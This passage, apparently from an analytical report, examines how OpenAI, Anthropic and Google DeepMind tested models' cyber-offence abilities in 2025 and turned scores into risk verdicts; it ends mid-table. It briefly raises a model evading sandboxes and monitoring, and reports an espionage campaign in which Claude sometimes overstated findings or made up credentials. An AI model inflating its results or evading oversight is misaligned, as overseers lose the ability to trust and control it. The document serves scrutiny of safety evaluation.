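Even a correct cut-off might not have stayed useful for long. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5, released that August, scored 27% on a CTF exercise, far below deep research's 47%. Because GPT-5 was the newer model, OpenAI had probably changed the challenges or the scoring.

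Even if all the assumptions hold, a model that scored 35% could have been either Low or Medium, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 75% would have meant High. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies' model reports, later objected to OpenAI's handling of the 70% score.

### Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical, seven weeks after OpenAI's first Medium rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI dropped the two levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That explanation fits the cyber ratings, where a Low and a Medium rating had led to much the same safeguards, but it fits the other areas less well, since OpenAI had cited Medium ratings there as a reason for strengthening its protections.

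Under the old scale, when a verdict rose from Low to Medium, readers of model reports could at least tell that the model was noticeably better at hacking than its predecessors. After the change, every model below High would get the same verdict.

OpenAI also rewrote the two levels it kept. A model can still reach either level by finding and exploiting flaws or by carrying out whole attacks.

| Level and ability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
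|---|---|---|
| High: flaws | Finds high-value exploits against hardened targets and develops proofs of concept, with no human intervention | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
| High: attacks | Given a detailed strategy, carries out such operations from end to end with no human intervention | Automates end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
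| Critical: flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects | Develops them in many hardened, real-world critical systems |
| Critical: attacks | Given only a broad goal, devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Essentially unchanged |

Most of the changes make the levels easier to reach. A reasonably hardened target is weaker than a hardened one, and "many" critical systems is a lower bar than all software. One change may make part of the High threshold harder to meet. The new definition no longer mentions giving the model a detailed strategy, so the model may have to plan the attack itself.

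The overall condition for the new High threshold is that the model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The two abilities in the table follow the words "including by". This could mean that a model reaches High only through one of them, or that they are examples and a model that removed the bottlenecks in some other way would also count.

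*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on LessWrong, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI might hugely increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. OpenAI could classify such a model as High if the two abilities are only examples. But its published tests in this period all measured what a model could do alone, so they might not have revealed this danger. The definition of Medium, which was based on time saved, had fit the danger better, but version 2 removed it without a replacement.

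#### Tests, decisions and safeguards

Version 2 divides tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that stand in for the capability threshold, and OpenAI runs them on every model the framework covers. Each has an "indicative threshold", a new name for an indicator threshold, which OpenAI sets in advance. "Deep dives" are slower checks on what the automated tests find, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI announced the new version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explaining that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

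The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. Scores above them do not decide the verdict alone, because it also depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The indicative thresholds therefore matter most when a model stays below them, and an outsider would need to know their values to judge whether the SAG was right to take no further action.

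OpenAI did not publish the numbers for its indicative thresholds, nor did it promise to. It promised to report the scope of its tests, the capability evaluations for each area and its reasoning for releasing a model, though it could redact or summarize this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

Decision-making changed little from the 2023 framework. The SAG makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, decides. SAG members serve one-year terms, and a chair appointed by the leadership makes final decisions within the group.

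OpenAI made a larger change to how it assesses safeguards. Under the old framework, it rated each model before and after mitigations by running the same tests on both versions, and could not release a model that still rated High afterwards. OpenAI now called that approach flawed. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI bases the verdict only on what the model can do, which it measures by testing a variant that almost never refuses. The SAG assesses the safeguards separately. OpenAI may release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

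If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model itself before using it widely inside the company. If such a model could act on its own for long periods and get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, the company might become unable to track every other risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

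### o3, o4-mini and the first cyber range

OpenAI applied version 2 the day after publishing it. On 16 April it released o3 and o4-mini, and the SAG determined that neither had reached High in any area. OpenAI (2025) reported CTF scores only for runs without browsing, because a model with browsing could look up the answers. The table compares these scores with the earlier results.

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Verdict |
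|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| o4-mini, no browsing | 80% | 55% | 41% | Not High |
| o3, no browsing | 89% | 68% | 59% | Not High |

The old scale would almost certainly have put o3 at Medium, since it beat deep research's offline score at every level. The rating for o4-mini is less clear, because its 41% falls inside the possible range for the Medium cut-off.

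The model report also introduced the cyber range that OpenAI had promised in February, which had two scenarios. The first imitated the network of a small online retailer. Starting from one machine inside the network, the model had to find the shop's internal systems, obtain credentials, run its own code on the web server, and take sensitive data from cloud storage. In the second, much smaller scenario, the model had to move from one machine to another and gain full control there.

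Neither scenario required a new kind of attack. The retailer scenario was difficult because the model didn't know where the weaknesses were and had to work out the right order of steps. OpenAI admitted that the smaller scenario was unrealistic, but included it because a model that failed the retailer scenario might still show some ability on the smaller one.

OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help:

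- In the normal setting, the model got only the goal and a key for access to the network.
- With hints, it also got a rough plan.
- With solver code, it got part of a program that solves the scenario.

OpenAI ran 30 trials per setting for the retailer and 16 for the smaller scenario. It scored the first two settings at pass@12 and the solver-code setting at pass@1.

No model solved either scenario unaided or with hints. With solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both, and OpenAI described their accuracy as reasonably high on the retailer scenario and high on the smaller one. Older models struggled with the retailer scenario even with the code, which they did not always read properly, though o1 and o3-mini could use it to solve the smaller scenario.

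OpenAI also tracked intermediate milestones to see how far the failed attempts got. On the retailer network, the models made little progress unaided. With hints, o3 and o4-mini got a good deal further but got stuck trying to run their own code on the web server. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone unaided but could not carry out the final step. OpenAI cautioned that the milestones were a rough measure because they left out some necessary steps that were too hard to detect.

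A score of zero also doesn't rule out a meaningful chance of success. If a model had a 9.5% chance of solving the retailer scenario on each run, independently of the others, it would still fail all 30 trials about 5% of the time, yet an attacker who could try 12 times would have a 70% chance of at least one success. By the same reasoning, 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of 17% per run, which would give the attacker an 89% chance. Rates that high are unlikely here, because OpenAI also got zeros from versions with and without browsing and with and without refusals, and the unaided models got stuck early on the retailer network. For the smaller scenario, where o4-mini came within a step of the goal, 16 failures are weaker evidence of a low success rate.

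### What would have made o3 High

OpenAI gave two reasons for its verdict. Neither model "was able to sufficiently succeed" on the professional CTFs, and neither could solve the range scenarios without solver code. This explanation was more informative than the single sentence behind the 2024 ratings because it identified the tests that had counted. But OpenAI did not say what CTF score would have been sufficient, or whether success on just one of the tests would have changed the verdict.

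The wording of the High threshold suggests that passing either the CTFs or the range would have been enough to reach it. High requires either of two abilities, and it seems natural to treat the CTFs as the test for finding and exploiting flaws and the range as the test for end-to-end operations. On that reading, OpenAI could rule out High only if a model failed both tests. But OpenAI did not match the tests to the abilities in this way. It listed both as measures of "vulnerability identification and exploitation", even though it described the range as a test of end-to-end operations.

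OpenAI may instead have required success on both tests, so that one failure was enough to rule out High and the other was only supporting evidence. Or it may have weighed both results in a general judgement, as version 2 allows. The two failures are consistent with all of these rules. But the rules would give different verdicts on a model that solved 90% of the professional CTFs and still failed on the range, and a reader of the April report could not have predicted which verdict OpenAI would publish.

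Even success on this range might not have led to a High verdict. OpenAI had deliberately built known weaknesses into the retailer network, so it was hardly a "reasonably hardened" target. A model that solved it would have shown that it could carry out a multi-step attack, but the SAG could still have asked for proof against a better-defended target.

The verdict was probably right, and outside tests by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) supported it. Pattern Labs gave the models 36 challenges in avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws. Each model solved 23, but neither solved any of the four hard ones. The models sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned a strategy that had been working. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion addresses uplift more directly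 than anything in OpenAI's own cyber tests, although Pattern Labs also inferred it from what the models did on their own. OpenAI had also given the US and UK government institutes early access for cyber tests, but it did not include their results.

OpenAI expected future models to do better on both range scenarios and had already started building harder ones. If the next model solved the retailer network but failed on a harder one, the SAG would have to decide which result mattered more. OpenAI first stated a rule for combining its tests later in 2025, when it required success on three of them.

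## 2025 at Anthropic: verdicts without a formal cyber threshold

Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyber in 2025. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with CBRN weapons and for automating AI research, but put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities to keep investigating. Anthropic was watching for models that could significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. It attached no particular safeguards to this ability, although the description reads much like a capability threshold, and noted only that such a model might need more than ASL-2, the safety level of all its models at the time. The 2025 revisions of the policy kept this arrangement.

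Anthropic gave its fullest explanation for having no formal cyber threshold in the November 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5. The policy covers catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. No cyberattack has yet caused that much harm, and Anthropic made no cyber commitments because it was too unsure whether one could.

The single-incident condition leaves out one of the dangers Anthropic was testing for. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic put the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and worried that models could greatly increase the number of small attacks. If AI raised the annual cost from $500 billion to $800 billion this way, the extra damage would be as large as a catastrophe's, even though no single incident would be catastrophic.

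Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so it instead published a judgement about how much harm the model could do. Such a judgement is harder to check than a claim about the model's ability, because it also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves.

Anthropic also had no fixed rule tying cyber results to a model's safety level. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. ASL-3 includes stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, which is useful if the model has strong hacking capabilities, but Anthropic focused its misuse safeguards on biology.

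For a full assessment, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticizes it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide on the safety level.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, on CTFs and three cyber ranges. It graded each task's difficulty from 0 to 10 with SOLVE, a scale developed by Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Tasks below 4 are easy, those from 4 to 6.9 medium, those from 7 to 8.9 hard, and the rest expert. Anthropic reported that the model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, up from 11 and 2 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

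Anthropic did not state a conclusion about how dangerous these abilities were. It wrote that it had not run the hardest tasks because the model "did not have wide success" on the medium ones. Irregular, which had worked on the tests, described the model as "responsibly secure", a phrase that does not correspond to any level in Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic followed a published rule in deciding to skip the hardest tasks. It would run them if a model solved medium challenges in network attacks, "pwn" (exploiting insecure software on a remote server) and at least one other category, or if security experts judged that the model significantly enhanced what unsophisticated attackers could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved medium challenges in web exploitation and cryptography but none in the network or pwn categories. This rule is the closest Anthropic came in 2025 to a written rule for aggregating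 cyber results, but it only determined whether to test further.

The ranges were simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The model attacked them through Incalmo, a set of tools that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built to handle the low-level steps of an attack. In two of the three ranges, it stole all the target data at least once in five attempts. Anthropic wrote separately that models could not yet succeed in this kind of environment alone, but that with the tools they had replicated an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic saw no immediate danger in the range results because Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios, but called the results a "foreshadowing" of how attackers and defenders might soon use models.

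### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released the two Claude 4 models in May. It published their results by category and difficulty, in more detail than OpenAI had for any model. The scores below are at pass@30, and the difficulty rows add up the category results.

| CTF challenges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7 of 8 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
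| Cryptography | 3 of 4 | 7 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Pwn | 5 of 13 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Network | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All easy | 12 of 22 | 21 of 29 | 23 of 29 |
| All medium | 3 of 11 | 2 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| All hard | Not run | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first column is not directly comparable with the others because Anthropic changed the set of challenges to include those from Cybench, the public benchmark that US AISI had used on o1. Each of the Claude 4 models solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran. Anthropic also listed forensics and miscellaneous challenges but gave no scores for them.

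Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It added that the improvement was "within expectation" given the models' general progress in coding and long tasks. But an expected improvement can still be dangerous, and Anthropic did not say what scores would have led it to a different conclusion.

Anthropic published no cut-offs for its cyber tests, though it did for one of its biology tests. On that test, a score below 50% helped rule out the ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% pointed to it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. In cyber, Opus 4 solved medium challenges in the network, pwn, web and cryptography categories, which met the February condition for running harder tests. Anthropic ran hard challenges on both models, but it did not mention the condition or explain what solving 3 of 14 meant.

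The February report contains an argument that would support the May conclusion. Anthropic wrote that a model must solve nearly 100% of the easy and medium pwn challenges before it can give meaningful help in cyber operations. Opus 4 solved five of seven, so if this requirement is correct, the model was not yet dangerous, whatever its other scores. But in May Anthropic weakened the requirement, writing that "consistent success" was "likely" a minimum, and did not use the argument in its conclusion. The requirement is also questionable, since a model that can't finish an exploit alone may still save an expert a lot of time.

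Anthropic may have based its decision on higher scores than the public saw. It tested several snapshots, or saved versions, of each model, including some without safety training. The internal report for its leadership included the scores achieved by any snapshot, but Anthropic generally published only those of the released model. Considering every snapshot is a cautious way to decide on safeguards.

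### The "key indicators"

Anthropic gave the most weight to network CTFs and cyber ranges, which it treated as "key indicators for catastrophic risk" because they cover an attack from reconnaissance to data theft. It used web, cryptography and pwn challenges mainly as evidence about lesser risks such as ransomware, though they could also reveal elite skill in a narrow area. OpenAI had similar reasons for building its own range. The weighting is sensible, but it does not establish how well a model must do on the key indicators to count as dangerous.

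Each of the four network challenges was worth 25 percentage points. Anthropic wrote that they resembled real networks closely enough to make "any success significant". Opus 4 solved two and Sonnet 4 solved one. No Claude model had previously solved any of them without special tools. These results were significant by Anthropic's own standard, but in its conclusion Anthropic treated them as part of the expected improvement.

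Anthropic published even less about the ranges. It gave no scores for Opus 4 and said only that the model, using Incalmo, achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three. It did not test Sonnet 4 on the ranges.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already stolen all the data in two of the ranges, so Opus 4 could only have improved on those by succeeding more often or taking more data in its failed attempts. On the third, Opus 4 may have taken slightly more data than its predecessor, or all of it. Opus 4 may therefore have received a reassuring verdict despite completing all three ranges in what Anthropic called its most realistic test of autonomous operations.

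Even then, the verdict could have been right. Anthropic wrote that success on the ranges could indicate significant potential to help both novices and experts if the model was also strong at low-level tasks. By this standard, a model needs both the ability to direct an attack and the technical skill to carry it out, and Incalmo supplied much of the technical skill. Opus 4 had solved only a third of the medium CTFs, so Anthropic could reasonably have judged its technical skill too weak. If so, Anthropic based its verdict on the ordinary CTFs rather than the key indicators. It would also mean that an attacker with good tools of their own could make up for much of the model's weakness.

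### What Pattern Labs added

In July, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published more about the Claude 4 tests. Anthropic's short summary, *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), is more striking in tone than the May report and describes models as "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios".

Irregular's full account, *From Scripts to Strategy*, gives the same number of solved challenges as the May report, 31 for Opus 4 and 25 for Sonnet 4, but it gives a total of 48 challenges, while the category totals in the May report add up to 58. Opus 4's success rate is therefore either 65% or 53%, and neither company explained the difference.

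The account reports that in one web challenge requiring several linked steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, Sonnet 4 succeeded only rarely, and Opus 4 succeeded in well over half. The May scores could not show how reliably a model succeeded, because pass@30 gives credit for a challenge if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of getting credit, almost the same as a model that succeeds in 60%, though the second would be far more dangerous on a live network.

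Pattern Labs also found that Opus 4 formed and tested hypotheses about where a weakness might be, while its predecessors mostly tried common types of flaw one by one. In another challenge, which required administrator access, Opus 4 departed from the standard method and found a route that suited the particular machine.

Both models often chose the right tool but then misread its output or used it incorrectly. Small setbacks could derail their plans, as Pattern Labs had also observed with OpenAI's o3. Sonnet 4 once failed to save a file because a folder did not exist. It created the folder but then abandoned the plan that required the file. While searching a network for a server, it skipped more than half of the possible addresses.

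These observations make Anthropic's conclusion more plausible, since a long operation gives a model many chances to lose track of what it is doing. But Pattern Labs gave no scores for the ranges and did not judge whether the models had reached a dangerous level, so the largest gap in the May report remained.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Opus 4.1, an update released in August, got a much lighter assessment. Anthropic's policy required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only some of its automated cyber tests and did not publish scores by category or any cyber range results.

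Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges and Opus 4 solved 16. But in May, Opus 4 had solved 22 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, so even if it had solved all five of the challenges later left out, its score should have been at least 17. At least one challenge that counted as solved in May no longer did in August, perhaps because Anthropic had run the test again. The two-challenge difference between the models is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.1 was better.

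Anthropic also wrote that the model remained below "ASL-4 thresholds in all evaluated domains", which it had said included cyber. Later in the same document, it acknowledged that its policy set no formal cyber threshold at any level.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, released in September, to be better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, hoping to help defenders. Its *System Card* (2025) for the model acknowledged that many of the same skills help attackers. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 because the model outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests. It listed better cyber capabilities among those results, but no cyber score required ASL-3.

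Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved just over 80% of 37 Cybench challenges within 30 attempts. Anthropic also tested it on 23 private challenges developed with Irregular, and gave the results by category and difficulty only in charts, which now showed pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt). Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier Claude models, mostly on medium and hard challenges, but scored close to zero at expert level.

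Anthropic made the ranges harder by replacing Incalmo with an ordinary command line, but it also relaxed the criterion for success. A model now needed to obtain only one critical asset, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed to extract all the target data. At least one model succeeded on each of four ranges, and Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure on those four. No model obtained anything on five other ranges.

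Anthropic inferred from those five failures that the model had a "critical gap" in its ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. It also cited expert testers who found the model could not conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Anthropic concluded that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophes. This conclusion was better reasoned than the one for Claude 4 because Anthropic identified the results that supported it.

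The inference still has weaknesses. If Anthropic made five attempts at each failed range, as it did on the others, a model with a 45% chance of success per attempt at one of them would still fail all five about one time in 20. An attacker also does not have to break into every type of network, so a criminal who can choose among thousands of companies may do well with a model that succeeds on four types and fails on five. However, even the ranges that models solved were deliberately vulnerable, which supports Anthropic's inference.

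Anthropic suspected that its tests understated what models could do. It wrote that larger budgets, better scaffolding and repeated attempts might already bring out considerably more ability.

### Claude Opus 4.5

In its November report on Opus 4.5, Anthropic returned to the May wording and concluded that the model "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It also stopped using the ASL-3 and ASL-4 cyber labels, which had suggested thresholds that did not exist.

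In the report's section on dangerous cyber capabilities, the only scores in the text were for Cybench. Opus 4.5 averaged 82% at pass@1, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. The change of measure makes the year's results hard to compare.

| Model | Cybench challenges run | Solved at least once | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 44% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 39 | 56% | Not stated |
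| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35 | 51% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | Just over 80% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | Not stated | 82% |

Cybench had few unsolved challenges left, and Anthropic had written in February that its threat model did not rest on it. Anthropic again called network challenges and ranges its key indicators, but this time it reported no range results. The text described 4 network challenges, while the chart gave results out of 6. In the other four categories, the charts included fewer challenges than the text described.

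Part of the conclusion was also out of date. Anthropic said the improved scores included "the first successful solve" of an unassisted network challenge by a Claude model. It had used the same phrase in May, when Opus 4 solved two, so the sentence was probably left over from that report. The error does not make the verdict wrong, but it suggests that Anthropic did not rewrite this part of its reasoning for a considerably stronger model.

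### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Eleven days before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up credentials, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

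Anthropic named the tool but not the underlying model. The model was probably Opus 4.1 or an older one, because Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, before Sonnet 4.5 came out on September 29.

Some security researchers questioned how much the AI had done. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out that the attackers had not invented anything new. Critics also objected that defenders could not check Anthropic's account because it had published no technical traces of the attacks. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* accepted the description of the campaign as "AI-orchestrated", but Irregular was Anthropic's testing partner and gave no independent evidence. In the Opus 4.5 report, Anthropic used the milder phrase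 "in part automated by AI".

The campaign is consistent with the verdict that Claude models were not catastrophically risky, because spying on a few organizations falls far short of causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the campaign does resemble a danger that Anthropic had described in May under the label ASL-3, in which elite attackers run many more operations in parallel, possibly with the help of specialized software.

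Anthropic's account of the campaign is harder to reconcile with the Sonnet 4.5 report, where Anthropic judged the newer model unable to conduct mostly autonomous operations. Anthropic published that judgement about two weeks after detecting the campaign, which it did not mention in the report's cyber conclusions. Both accounts can be true, since people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. If the sceptics are right to doubt the 80 to 90% figure, the accounts conflict even less.

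But the attackers had also built software to direct Claude and connect it to ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic had removed that kind of help from its ranges in September, so the five failures showed what Sonnet 4.5 could do with a command line, not what a well-resourced group could do with the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model, had taken all the data in two ranges with Incalmo. Tests with such tools were more relevant to assessing how much Claude could help state-backed attackers, and Anthropic published no scores from them after February.

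In the Opus 4.5 report, Anthropic acknowledged that greater autonomy might change the threat and require it to reconsider its tests and safeguards. It promised to increase its efforts against misuse and to keep publishing capability reports and threat intelligence, but it still did not set a cyber threshold.

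## 2025 at Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and the cost of an attack

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind had formal cyber thresholds throughout 2025, and one of them included a number until September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published in February, had an autonomy level and an uplift level, both defined by how much a model cuts the cost of an attack. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the autonomy level and reworded the uplift level.

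| Critical Capability Level (CCL) | Version 2, February | Version 3, September |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Drastically reduces the cost of end-to-end attacks on organizations with limited security, for example by automating them fully | Dropped |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Significantly assists high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
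| Baseline for uplift | AI tools of 2024 | No generative AI |

High-impact attacks in version 2 included stealing sensitive data from well-defended organizations and causing large, predictable effects on critical national infrastructure. The new uplift level concerned fairly well-resourced attackers rather than the amateurs considered in the 2024 framework's enablement level. The concern was that these attackers, who can already carry out severe attacks, would attack much more often if each operation cost a tenth as much.

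This level was more precise than OpenAI's High threshold because a tenfold saving can, at least in principle, be measured. Version 3 replaced the saving with expected harm. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind said it wanted to assess harm in the real world instead of "primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". One argument for the change is that a large saving on an attack does no damage if nobody wants to carry it out. But the new level requires a judgement about harm, as Anthropic's verdicts did, and outsiders will find that harder to check than a saving. Google DeepMind acknowledged in version 3 that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

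It is unclear whether the new wording is stricter. The change of baseline alone would make the level slightly easier to reach. If an attack costs $1 million without AI and $800,000 with the tools of 2024, a tenfold saving means cutting the cost to $80,000 on the old baseline and to $100,000 on the new one. But version 3 no longer requires a tenfold saving, and its wording can also be more lenient. In the CBRN area, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning score under version 2, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not under version 3. Google DeepMind described version 3 as better calibrated to real-world harm.

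Version 3 gives no reason for dropping the autonomy level. Google DeepMind was already ambivalent about the level in February, when it noted that people with limited expertise could attack poorly secured organizations without AI, and that defences might improve as models did. Without that level, a model that made it very cheap to attack thousands of small companies would reach a cyber CCL only if those attacks counted as high-impact.

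Google DeepMind could still have released a model that reached a CCL. Both versions of the framework recommend protecting such a model's weights at the second of RAND's five security levels, and the company reported in August that its security was already at that level. The main new requirement would have been a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, which an internal body had to approve before release.

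### From alert to verdict

To reach a verdict, Google DeepMind first runs the early warning evaluations it planned in 2024 and compares the scores with an alert threshold set well below the CCL. A score under the threshold is enough for a verdict of "not reached". It also means that Google DeepMind does not expect any model to reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

The second step begins when a model scores above the alert threshold. The company assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. Under version 2, the plan could range from more frequent testing to pausing a release or further development. Google DeepMind (2025) left approval of the plan to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

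This procedure assumes that models improve gradually. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL has to be larger than any likely jump in capability between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind stated this assumption and said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the procedure.

A score above one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds suggests that a model may already be High, whereas Google DeepMind expects a model to pass the alert threshold some time before it reaches the CCL. A verdict of "alert threshold reached, CCL not reached" is therefore consistent. But once a model has passed the alert threshold, its verdict depends entirely on the second step, and neither version of the framework gives a score or an aggregation rule for that step. By November, Google DeepMind had at least stated that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a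 CCL, it says so publicly and applies the safeguards.

### Estimating the cost of an attack

A threshold about cost requires a way to convert test results into money or time. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed one in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argued that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They compared their method to how statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a representative basket of goods, except that their basket contains typical cyberattacks.

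Google DeepMind researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued, along with records of major incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack that are common, do serious damage and could benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two common ways of attacking websites. They then used a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin to divide each kind of attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

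Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They drew on detailed timelines of past breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in historical cases. Where a stage was demanding and AI might plausibly make it easier, they selected challenges to test the skills it requires. The last step of the method is to run the challenges and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more time, effort or expertise a model could save attackers.

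To see how savings at single stages add up, suppose a four-stage attack costs $100,000 and a model cuts the cost of three stages by 90% but cannot help with the fourth.

| Stage | Cost without the model | Saving | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $20,000 | 90% | $2,000 |
| Building the tools | $50,000 | 90% | $5,000 |
| Staying hidden in the network | $20,000 | None | $20,000 |
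| Taking the data | $10,000 | 90% | $1,000 |
| Whole attack | $100,000 | 72% | $28,000 |

The saving on the whole attack is the average of the savings at each stage, weighted by what the stage costs:

0.2 × 90% + 0.5 × 90% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%.

The attack is now about 3.6 times cheaper, well short of the tenfold saving in version 2. Even if the model made the other three stages free, the attacker would still pay $20,000 to stay hidden, so the attack could never be more than five times cheaper. In general, a tenfold saving is possible only if the stages the model can't help with make up no more than 10% of the original cost.

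This calculation applies to attackers who can handle the remaining stage themselves. For a well-resourced group, a stage the model cannot do only limits the saving. An amateur who cannot stay hidden, however much he spends, gains much less because that one stage still stops him from finishing the attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested their method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training. The model solved 11 of them: both warm-up tasks, 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It did best at operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), where it succeeded 40% of the time. Its success rate was 30% in developing malware, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that evasion may depend less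 on writing long sequences of commands without syntax errors, which the model often failed to do.

That finding is useful because developers' tests concentrate on exploitation and could miss a model's ability to help attackers stay hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". But they based this judgement on solve rates and a heat map of possible savings rather than a cost differential score, so they did not show how much cheaper the model would make any of the seven attacks.

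### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's technical report on its 2025 model family, describes the first use of the new challenges in a verdict. Google DeepMind dropped the two warm-up tasks and called the other 48 its "key skills" benchmark. It also ran an older set of CTFs, the autonomous offence suite. Easy challenges were at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced security professional.

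The table gives the number of challenges solved by this model and the next two that Google DeepMind assessed.

| Test set | Difficulty | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
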